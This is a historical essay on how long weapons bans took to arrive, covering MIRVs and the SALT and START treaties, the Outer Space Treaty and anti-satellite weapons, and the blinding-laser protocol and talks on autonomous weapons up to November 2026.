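Each government's proposal left it free to do what it needed next. Under the American terms, the United States, which had almost finished testing, could have legally built and stored thousands of MIRVs, while the Soviet Union could not have tested even one. Under the Soviet terms, Soviet engineers could have caught up on testing, and the Americans would have had no way to check what they did afterward. A ban on testing, production and deployment would have closed both loopholes. A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston,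 that Washington had refused the delegation's request to add a production ban to its proposal.

The United States put its first MIRVs into silos in June 1970, about ten weeks after the Senate vote. In November the Soviet delegation renewed its offer of a ban on production and deployment. A presidential advisory committee urged Nixon to also ask for a test ban, which American intelligence could monitor without inspectors. The committee pointed out that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection, according to a document from the National Security Archive. The White House did not take the advice.

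The first MIRV deployment came twenty-two months after the first test. Talks were under way for only the last seven of those months, and included proposals on MIRVs for only the last two. The agreements of 1972 took thirty months to negotiate. At that pace, even talks that opened in the autumn of 1968 would have produced a treaty only after deployment had begun, and a faster test programme would have left even less time. A pause in testing would have been quicker to arrange, as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had shown.

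The naval powers took more than fifteen years to hold talks on the *Dreadnought*. With MIRVs, a forum and experienced negotiators were already in place, and both governments had proposed a ban in writing. These advantages were not enough, because the White House wanted the weapon and each successful test made a ban harder to verify and less attractive to the side that was behind.

### Did the United States want a ban?

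Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983, he wrote that Johnson had taken the decision and that the Nixon administration had made it irrevocable for three reasons. MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could answer the rapid Soviet build-up. Officials doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. The Soviets had also ignored American hints about a ban.

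The first reason is fair. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the United States had added none since 1967. The second is hard to reconcile with the administration's argument to Congress at the time, which was that it needed money for missile defences because the SS-9 endangered American silos. The third is the weakest, because Smith was under orders not to explore the subject, and the Soviet delegation offered a ban, though a flawed one, in April 1970 and again in November.

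Kieninger goes further, arguing that Kissinger insisted on inspections and left production out of the proposed MIRV ban so that Moscow would refuse. Nixon had told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the new agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. His deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that MIRVs gave the United States 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700, although the Soviet Union had more launchers.

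Several historians see this as policy rather than oversight. Maurer, who read the 1922 battleship ratio as a way to keep an advantage, distinguishes "cooperative" arms controllers such as Smith, who wanted both countries to remain vulnerable to retaliation, from "competitive" ones such as Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted to limit Soviet strengths and protect American ones. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), argues that American leaders did not trust mutual deterrence to be stable and used the talks to move the competition from numbers to technology. Cameron adds a motive that had little to do with winning a war. Improving the arsenal reassured allies and sceptics at home that the United States could still keep its promises, which gave allies less reason to build their own bombs.

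There was also a military argument for keeping MIRVs. Soviet missiles were larger, and according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, warned that without MIRVs the Soviet Union might have three times the American throw weight, the total payload its missiles could carry. But larger missiles can also carry more MIRVs, so the American advantage would last only until Soviet engineers caught up. Deployment continued even though the programme had also lost its original purpose by 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, far too few to stop an American attack.

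The evidence that the White House chose to keep its lead is strong, but it is much less certain that this choice prevented a ban. Senior Soviet officials later told the delegation member interviewed by WGBH that they believed Moscow would have accepted a test ban. However, this is a recollection of what those officials thought others would have decided, and the only ban the Soviet Union formally offered would have let it finish testing.

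### Limits after both sides had the weapon

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deployed them on land in 1974, four years after the United States. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the strategist Thomas Schelling recognised that the 1972 agreement made this worse in one respect, because it held the number of silos steady while the number of warheads that could hit them grew.

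Kissinger now wanted to limit MIRVs. In May 1973 he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing them on its land-based missiles, although the United States already had them on its own land-based missiles. Leonid Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

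Ford and Brezhnev's figures became the basis of SALT II, signed in June 1979. Because a closed silo hid a missile's warheads, the negotiators counted every missile of a type that had ever flown with MIRVs as if it carried them. This worked for a ceiling, but it could not have made a ban possible, because both countries had already deployed such missiles. The ceilings were generous enough that the Soviet Union could have deployed 1,200 more weapons under them, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate, and it never entered into force.

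START I, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty in force to limit warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 under its counting rules and let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections in 1970, but by 1991 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut military spending and was willing to accept them.

START II came closest to undoing the decision of 1970. George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in January 1993, and it would have left every land-based missile with one warhead. Submarines could have kept their MIRVs because they are hard to find, which gives an enemy little reason to strike first. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, and Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on condition that the United States stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left that treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared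 that START II no longer bound it, so the ban never took effect.

### Dates and lags

Both lags run from the first flight test, on 16 August 1968.

| Stage | Limit on warheads (START I) | Ban on land-based MIRVs (START II) |
|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | April 1970 | April 1970 |
| Start of serious negotiation | 21 November 1972 | early 1992 |
| Signature | 31 July 1991 | 3 January 1993 |
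| Entry into force | 5 December 1994 | never |
| Waiting time | 4 years 3 months | about 23½ years |
| Negotiating time | 18 years 8 months | about 1 year |
| Lag | 22 years 11 months | open, 58 years by December 2026 |

Negotiating time for START I is counted from the opening of the SALT II talks, because START's negotiators built on SALT II's definitions and counting rules. Counting from the separate START talks of June 1982 would move almost ten years from negotiating time to waiting time. The Helsinki talks of November 1969 do not qualify as the start, since the American delegates had no authority to settle anything about MIRVs. Counting them would shorten the waiting time to fifteen months, even though an early meeting achieves little when one side has orders not to discuss the weapon. The limits on warheads lapsed when New START, START I's successor, expired in February 2026.

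## Space systems: a quick treaty on orbital nuclear weapons and none on anti-satellite weapons

In January 1967, less than ten years after the first satellite, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. As far as anyone knows, no country has ever put one there. There has never been a similar treaty on weapons that attack satellites, although the United States first tested one in 1959.

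### Sputnik and Starfish Prime

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, on a rocket it had built as an intercontinental missile. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the United States had proposed international checks on the testing of space objects early that year, but the Soviet Union, then testing its first long-range missile, did not accept them. In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the United Nations to apply to space the principles of the Antarctic Treaty, which had closed that continent to military activity. Soviet leaders would restrict space to peaceful uses only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles.

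On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific to study the effects of high-altitude nuclear explosions. There is almost no air at that height to carry a blast, so the danger to satellites came from electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in an artificial radiation belt. Stassinopoulos (2015) reports in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* that seven satellites failed within months, mostly because the radiation ruined their solar cells. The first to fail was Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, which received about 100 times the expected radiation dose. Only about two dozen satellites were working at the time, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*, and the explosion also damaged Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite.

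The belt lasted at least ten years, according to National Geographic. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan on 28 October 1962, the day the Cuban missile crisis ended, created another belt farther out, but its electrons lasted only weeks or months. Nuclear explosions in space harmed satellites regardless of who owned them, and the Americans had damaged their own satellites and an ally's.

The test ban of August 1963 outlawed further explosions of this kind, and the Soviet position on space changed quickly. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and he no longer linked it to foreign bases. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the United States did not intend to put any there. Four weeks after Gromyko's speech, the Assembly unanimously called on all states to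 keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution was not binding and had no verification provisions, but American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

### Why agreement was easy

A missile could do most of what an orbital bomb could do, and do it better. A missile in a silo can reach a target on the other side of the world in about half an hour, and its crew can repair it. A bomb in low orbit passes within reach of a given city only a few times a day because the Earth turns beneath it, so a country would need many bombs in orbit to always have one in position. The bomb would also be harder to aim, nobody could service it, and a fault might bring it down on the wrong country, including the one that launched it.

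Neither government gave up a weapon that its forces relied on, and the same was true of the governments that banned gas shells in 1899. Unlike gas, orbital bombs stayed unattractive, which is probably the main reason the 1967 treaty has held for so long.

### What Article IV forbids and permits

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties on the same day, 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. By September they had settled most provisions in Geneva. By December they had resolved the rest in private talks, including access to facilities on the Moon and the use of military personnel in exploration. States began signing the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, the US Senate approved it unanimously in April, and it entered into force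 on 10 October. China joined in 1983, and NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* lists 116 parties.

Article IV is stricter about the Moon and other celestial bodies than about the rest of space. On celestial bodies, it forbids military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon, though soldiers may take part in research. In orbit and elsewhere in space, the only weapons it forbids states to station are "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", which lawyers usually take to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains.

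A state may therefore put guns, lasers, jammers or missile interceptors in orbit. It may also send nuclear missiles through space to their targets, as every intercontinental missile does. Some analysts argue that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out all weapons, but the major space powers have not behaved as if they agreed. Military satellites were in regular use when the treaty was signed, and the treaty does not restrict them.

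### Three-quarters of an orbit

In 1962 Khrushchev boasted of missiles that could approach the United States from any direction. Soviet engineers began testing such a weapon in 1965, which became known as the fractional orbital bombardment system. A large missile placed a warhead in an orbit roughly 150 kilometres up, and a braking rocket brought it down before it completed one orbit.

An ordinary Soviet missile would have flown over the Arctic and risen more than 1,000 kilometres, where American warning radars could easily detect it. The new warhead could come from the south, where the United States had few radars, and it flew so low that any radars in its path would detect it late. This approach required a smaller warhead and reduced accuracy.

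Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced the Soviet programme on 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. He said that it did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests had not carried nuclear weapons. His reading has a weakness, because an object can be in orbit without completing a circuit. But challenging his reading would have put at risk a treaty the United States wanted, over a weapon it did not much fear. The Soviet Union took advantage of the treaty's wording, much as Germany had taken advantage of an earlier rule's wording by releasing gas from cylinders at Ypres.

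The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles from 1969. Their advantage shrank within a few years, as the United States launched satellites that could detect the heat of a launch whichever way the missile then flew. SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but never took effect, banned these missiles by name, and the Soviet Union had taken the launchers out of service by about 1983. China flew a similar system with a gliding warhead in 2021, and no treaty in force mentions fractional orbits.

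### Satellites as inspectors

The Outer Space Treaty did not ban reconnaissance satellites, which soon made other treaties possible. The United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite in August 1960. Within about a year, photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than American officials had feared. The Soviet Union called for a ban on spying from space in 1962 but dropped the demand in 1963, when it had working reconnaissance satellites of its own.

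Satellites can count silos, which are large, stay in one place and take many months to build, and can photograph submarines under construction. They cannot see inside a missile. This is why the 1972 agreements limited launchers.

In both agreements, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" or to deliberately hide what those means were checking. The phrase covered satellites without naming them. The American government did not publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from orbit.

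The promise protected satellites used to check compliance with the agreements, but it was unclear whether it covered communications and navigation satellites, and both governments could still build and test weapons against satellites of any kind. Later missile treaties repeated the promise, which lapsed when the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

### Tests from 1959 and talks in 1978

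On 13 October 1959 an American bomber launched a missile that passed about six kilometres from the satellite Explorer 6, close enough for a nuclear warhead to have disabled it. From 1964 to 1975 the United States kept nuclear missiles on Johnston Island for use against satellites, though the Starfish Prime test had shown that firing one would endanger American satellites too.

The Soviet Union built an anti-satellite weapon that did not need a nuclear warhead. Its interceptor entered an orbit close to the target's, approached within a few hours and exploded into fragments. The weapon first worked in 1968. The Soviet Union stopped testing it after 1971 but resumed in 1976. President Gerald Ford approved a new American anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, days before leaving office. His successor, Jimmy Carter, continued the programme and proposed talks on limiting such weapons.

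American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, then in Bern and Vienna the next year. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to dismantle its anti-satellite interceptor, while their own new weapon was still years from its first test. The Soviet delegation objected to the space shuttle, then under development, because it could take a satellite out of orbit. It also wanted to keep the right to act against satellites that it regarded as hostile, and would not agree to protect other countries' satellites. Some American officers did not want a ban, because Soviet radar satellites could find American warships at sea. The talks broke off in June 1979, and the invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any prospect of a fourth round.

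President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield ruled out a ban on anti-satellite weapons for the rest of the decade. The plan depended partly on weapons in space, which a ban would have prevented. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, opponents of arms control in Reagan's administration also used the plan to block agreements generally. In 1984 the administration told Congress that it could see no way to verify a comprehensive ban.

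The United States and the Soviet Union limited their tests anyway. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1982 and declared a moratorium the next year. In September 1985 an American fighter aircraft fired a missile that destroyed an old American satellite, and Congress then barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing. No country shot down a satellite for the next 21 years. These limits depended on an American budget law and a Soviet announcement, neither of which applied to China.

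### Debris

China shot down one of its own weather satellites on 11 January 2007 without warning other governments. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges a state to consult others before an experiment that it has reason to believe would cause harmful interference with their peaceful activities in space. Three other countries have since destroyed satellites. The counts below are approximate and include only pieces large enough for radar to track, usually those wider than about ten centimetres.

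| Test | Height of target | Tracked pieces | Fate of the debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1985 | 530 km | 285 | gone by the early 2000s |
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | 3,500 | most still in orbit |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | 175 | gone within two years |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | 130 | gone by 2022 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | 1,800 | most gone |

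How long the debris lasted depended mostly on the target's altitude. At 250 kilometres, thin air drags fragments down within weeks or months. At 860 kilometres there is so little air that many will stay up for decades, moving fast enough to wreck a satellite if they hit one. The Russian test endangered the crew members of the International Space Station, some of whom were Russian.

### The moratorium, the resolution and the veto

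In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the Earth. More than thirty other governments have since made similar promises. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions. Of the three countries besides the United States that had destroyed satellites, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained.

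The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could destroy a satellite, and it could go on practising against missiles and empty points in space. China and Russia had also shown by then that their weapons worked, so a ban on tests was not obviously unfair to them. Their larger complaint was that the resolution did not limit American development or possession of the weapons, or anything stationed in orbit. But the pledge does have one real advantage, because anyone with a good radar can see whether a state has broken it.

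In February 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon that it would place in orbit to attack satellites, which Russia denied. In April the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. An amendment by Russia and China to extend the text to all weapons in space had failed.

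Article XII lets parties visit each other's installations on the Moon, but the treaty provides no inspection of satellites. Radar can track an object in orbit but cannot show whether it carries a warhead. This did not matter much while nobody wanted orbital bombs to use against cities. A nuclear weapon in orbit might be more useful against satellites, especially to a country that relies on them less than its enemy does. There are now more than 10,000 working satellites, so a repeat of Starfish Prime would do far more damage than the original. However, a missile launched from the ground could cause the same explosion. The American accusation also remains unproved in public.

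### What counts as a space weapon

In February 2008 an American warship destroyed a failing satellite with a modified SM-3, an interceptor built to shoot down missiles. A satellite is in some ways an easier target than a missile, because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys. Any country with interceptors that reach high enough therefore has a weapon against low satellites, and a treaty that banned all such weapons would ban much of missile defence.

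Civilian craft raise the same difficulty. A spacecraft that can approach a failing satellite, grip it and move it to another orbit can do the same to a healthy one. The American company Northrop Grumman demonstrated this ability on a civil mission in 2020, and China did so in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Jammers are even harder to identify because they look like communications satellites and leave no debris.

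In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty to ban weapons placed in space, and they revised it in 2014. It defined these weapons as devices specially produced or converted to damage or disrupt other objects. This resembles the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, but that test works partly because inspectors can visit a factory and ask what a chemical is for, and nobody can board a satellite to check its purpose. The draft also left out missiles fired from the ground, which both countries had.

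Each side has thus proposed to restrict the weapons that worry it most in the other's arsenal. The Chinese and Russian draft would have stopped the orbital interceptors that American planners have wanted since the 1980s, while the American moratorium applies to the ground-launched missiles that China and Russia had recently tested. The MIRV proposals of 1970 had the same flaw. A treaty covering both kinds of weapon would be fairer, but nobody has found a definition that would cover both, and the people running every missile defence programme would object.

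### Weapons in orbit by 2026

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons", the first such admission by an American official. He would not elaborate. Victoria Samson, who studies space security at the Secure World Foundation, said that this was the first time any government had acknowledged "an actually designed weapon", as opposed to a satellite that could serve as one, and suggested that Meink might have meant jammers (Smith, 2026).

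In late October China fired a projectile from its Shiyan-33 satellite, which Chinese state media had said was for studying the space environment. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cites three people who said the target was a missile launched from Earth. On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed that China had used a weapon, but he described the ground launch as an attempt to disguise the test. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander*, notes that Paparo's account leaves it unclear whether the missile was a target. It is also not publicly known whether the projectile hit anything.

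American officials also saw the Chinese weapon as a threat to satellites, and one called it a "system of many targets". An American company photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 kilometres away and found solar panels ten metres across and what it took to be movable thrusters. But outside observation could not prove what the satellite was for until it fired.

The United States plans its own orbital interceptors under Golden Dome, its missile defence programme. The Pentagon expects the programme to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years, and a first test could come in 2028. Samson pointed out that the Earth turns beneath interceptors, as it does beneath orbital bombs, so covering the whole planet would take thousands of interceptors.

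The United States depends on satellites more than any other country, as Samson argues, which is a reason for it to want a treaty. But its enemies now depend on satellites too, so if it fears attacks that rely on them, it has a reason to keep weapons that could disable them, even if it would lose more than others in a war in space. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the US Space Force, said in September that its orbital weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) takes this to mean that the United States might disable satellites that help an enemy find targets. It cites a CNN report that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack in March that wounded 12 Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia.

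The usefulness of anti-satellite weapons therefore seems to explain the missing treaty better than the difficulty of defining them. China and Russia voted against the 2022 resolution, although it concerned only destructive tests, which are easy to define and detect. The definition problem still matters because governments that do not want a treaty can cite it as a respectable reason to refuse one.

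Diplomacy has meanwhile moved slowly. In August 2026 the European Union asked the UN's Conference on Disarmament for norms of responsible behaviour alongside future binding agreements (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of rising threats in space*, 2026). In December a second year of UN talks in Geneva on preventing conflict in space ended with very little progress (Newsroom America, *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates*, 2026). Meink said in September that the Golden Dome interceptors had gone from first contract to flight-ready hardware in less than a year.

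### Dates and lags

No country is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit, so the lag for the Outer Space Treaty is, strictly speaking, negative and can't be measured. The table instead counts from the launch of Sputnik, when such a weapon became possible. For anti-satellite weapons, it counts from the first American test.

| Stage | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Anti-satellite weapons |
|---|---|---|
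| Starting point | 4 October 1957 | 13 October 1959 |
| First formal proposal | 22 September 1960 | March 1977 |
| Start of serious negotiation | 16 June 1966 | 8 June 1978 |
| Signature | 27 January 1967 | none |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1967 | none |
| Waiting time | 8 years 8½ months | 18 years 8 months |
| Negotiating time | 7½ months | talks failed |
| Lag | 9 years 4 months from Sputnik | open, 67 years by December 2026 |

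The first lag would be six years if it ended with the UN resolution of October 1963, but that resolution was not binding. One could also argue that the second lag ended after 12 years and 7 months, when the two countries promised in 1972 not to interfere with monitoring satellites. That promise restricted how they could use anti-satellite weapons but did not limit the weapons themselves.

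## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: two results from the same forum

In October 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had fielded them in quantity. Since 2014, governments in the same forum have discussed weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument on these weapons, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

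### A convention that works by consensus

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in Geneva in October 1980. Most of its rules about weapons are in separate protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. The original three cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The convention now has 128 parties, which meet every year, hold a larger review conference about every five years, and can add protocols on new weapons.

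The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Great powers would probably not have joined a body that could outvote them on their own weapons, and rules that leave those powers out do little. But a party can avoid being bound without a veto, by declining to accept a new protocol. The veto lets it stop others from adopting a rule under the convention that critics could then cite against it.

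### Lasers aimed at eyes

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, concentrating the light about 100,000 times. A beam too weak to warm the skin can therefore burn the retina before the person blinks, and no treatment restores the destroyed tissue. An infrared beam is invisible, so the victim gets no warning.

Britain put lasers on some of its warships during the 1982 Falklands War to dazzle Argentine pilots, but did not use them in action. By the early 1990s the US armed forces had about ten tactical laser projects. The Army sent two prototypes of Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser, to the Gulf for the 1991 war, and was about to start producing another laser that soldiers would mount on a rifle. The Pentagon described these as weapons against gunsights and night-vision equipment, but a beam that enters a gunsight can also reach the eye behind it. In 1995 Norinco,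 a Chinese state arms company, was openly selling the ZM-87, a laser it advertised as able to injure enemy soldiers' eyes from two kilometres or more.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists, lawyers and military officers to study it. The ICRC based its case on an old rule of war that forbids weapons causing unnecessary suffering. American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that lasers were lawful against soldiers, and some officers thought blinding a man was kinder than killing him. Campaigners answered that most wounded soldiers recover to some degree but blinded soldiers do not, and that armies would use lasers alongside bullets, so blindness would add to the deaths instead of replacing them.

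Sweden pressed for a protocol when experts met in 1994 to prepare the convention's first review conference. The United States was reluctant, partly because its forces used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and it feared that soldiers could be charged over accidents. Human Rights Watch published details of the American projects in May 1995, and members of Congress objected to them. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. The conference opened in Vienna that month and on 13 October adopted Protocol IV, which closely followed Perry's wording. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October too.

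### What Protocol IV forbids and permits

The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It also forbids states to transfer these weapons to anyone else. The phrase "or as one of their combat functions" rules out the "sole object" argument that German designers had used for their gas shells in 1915.

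The protocol bans using or transferring blinding lasers, but it lets states make and keep them, and it has no inspectors. States may also use lasers that dazzle temporarily, find ranges, guide bombs or destroy optical equipment, even if someone looking through the equipment goes blind, because the protocol exempts blindness that is a side effect of a legitimate use. The newer high-energy lasers that burn through drones are lawful for the same reason. Armies must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people.

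The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons entered into force on 30 July 1998. China joined that year, Russia and Britain in 1999, and the United States in 2009. No army is known to have used lasers to blind enemy soldiers on any scale since the protocol took effect.

Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke scatters the beam, goggles can block it, and the soldier firing it cannot easily tell whether it has worked. A machine gun does the same job without these drawbacks. The lasers that armies depended on stayed lawful. The same conference in Vienna also tried to restrict anti-personnel mines, which armies laid by the million, but could not agree. The parties adopted only modest limits on mines in 1996, and governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW the next year, without the United States, Russia or China.

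States gave up little by banning blinding lasers, but this only partly explains the ban, since the Pentagon gave up a weapon it was about to produce and a Chinese company lost an export. The campaign seems to have mattered because the military gain was small enough for public criticism to outweigh it. Officials also had to consider that American soldiers might one day face a cheap weapon like the ZM-87.

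### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, that autonomous weapons are usually understood as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Some have existed for decades. Since about 1980, ships have carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy drone, from about 1990, circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve falls outside the definition, even if the person approves them in seconds.

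States still have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", which is in the expert group's title. Most others wanted to drop it, because keeping it might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a wider definition might include guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues think states' interests lie behind these technical-sounding disputes, because the definition determines whose weapons a future rule would cover.

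### From the 2013 mandate to the 2026 conference

In April 2013 the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, called on states to pause the development of autonomous weapons, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work the same month. That November the CCW's parties agreed to an informal meeting of experts, held over four days in May 2014. A formal group of governmental experts replaced the informal meetings in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, and another is that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

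The review conference of December 2021 failed to agree on steps towards new law. A campaign press release published by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, blamed a minority that included the United States and Russia for using the consensus rule to block the rest. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the official record, CCW (2025), but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. The group worked from a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Many governments favoured banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restricting all others.

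Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | a report on states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | two days of consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
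| October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | "advance to negotiations" |

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new American administration.

Inside the CCW, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text also rose, from just over 40 to more than 70 during the expert group's March 2026 session, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to in den Bosch's statement to a UN committee preparing the review conference (United Nations, 2026).

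### Five days in Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. In October 2026 they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

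The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes what happened to Schialer's text. Most delegations had backed the proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main clauses were all in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol" and then a plain "protocol". The next version proposed an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions and that states would presume to be a protocol, and the version after that dropped the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected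 to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The parties adopted this text on 21 November. It gives the group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. States will decide only when the drafting ends whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

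The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement. He told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can merely regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Its regret seems justified. Between 2023 and 2026, the mandate advanced by only one drafting stage, from elements of an instrument to the instrument itself. The nature of that instrument is still undecided, and any party can still veto the last step.

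### Who wants what

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and wants each country to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Russia holds that existing law already governs these weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed a binding treaty. These three, with Belarus and North Korea, cast the only votes against the UN resolution of October 2026. Britain did not join an appeal by 50 states that month for a strict negotiating mandate, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report.

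China's position is less clear. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defines them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately, and that can learn beyond what people expect. No general would want such a weapon, so banning it would not restrict China. China abstained on the 2025 resolution and did not vote against the one in 2026. Supporters of a treaty could not count on China's support, but China did not have to object at the conference because Russia did.

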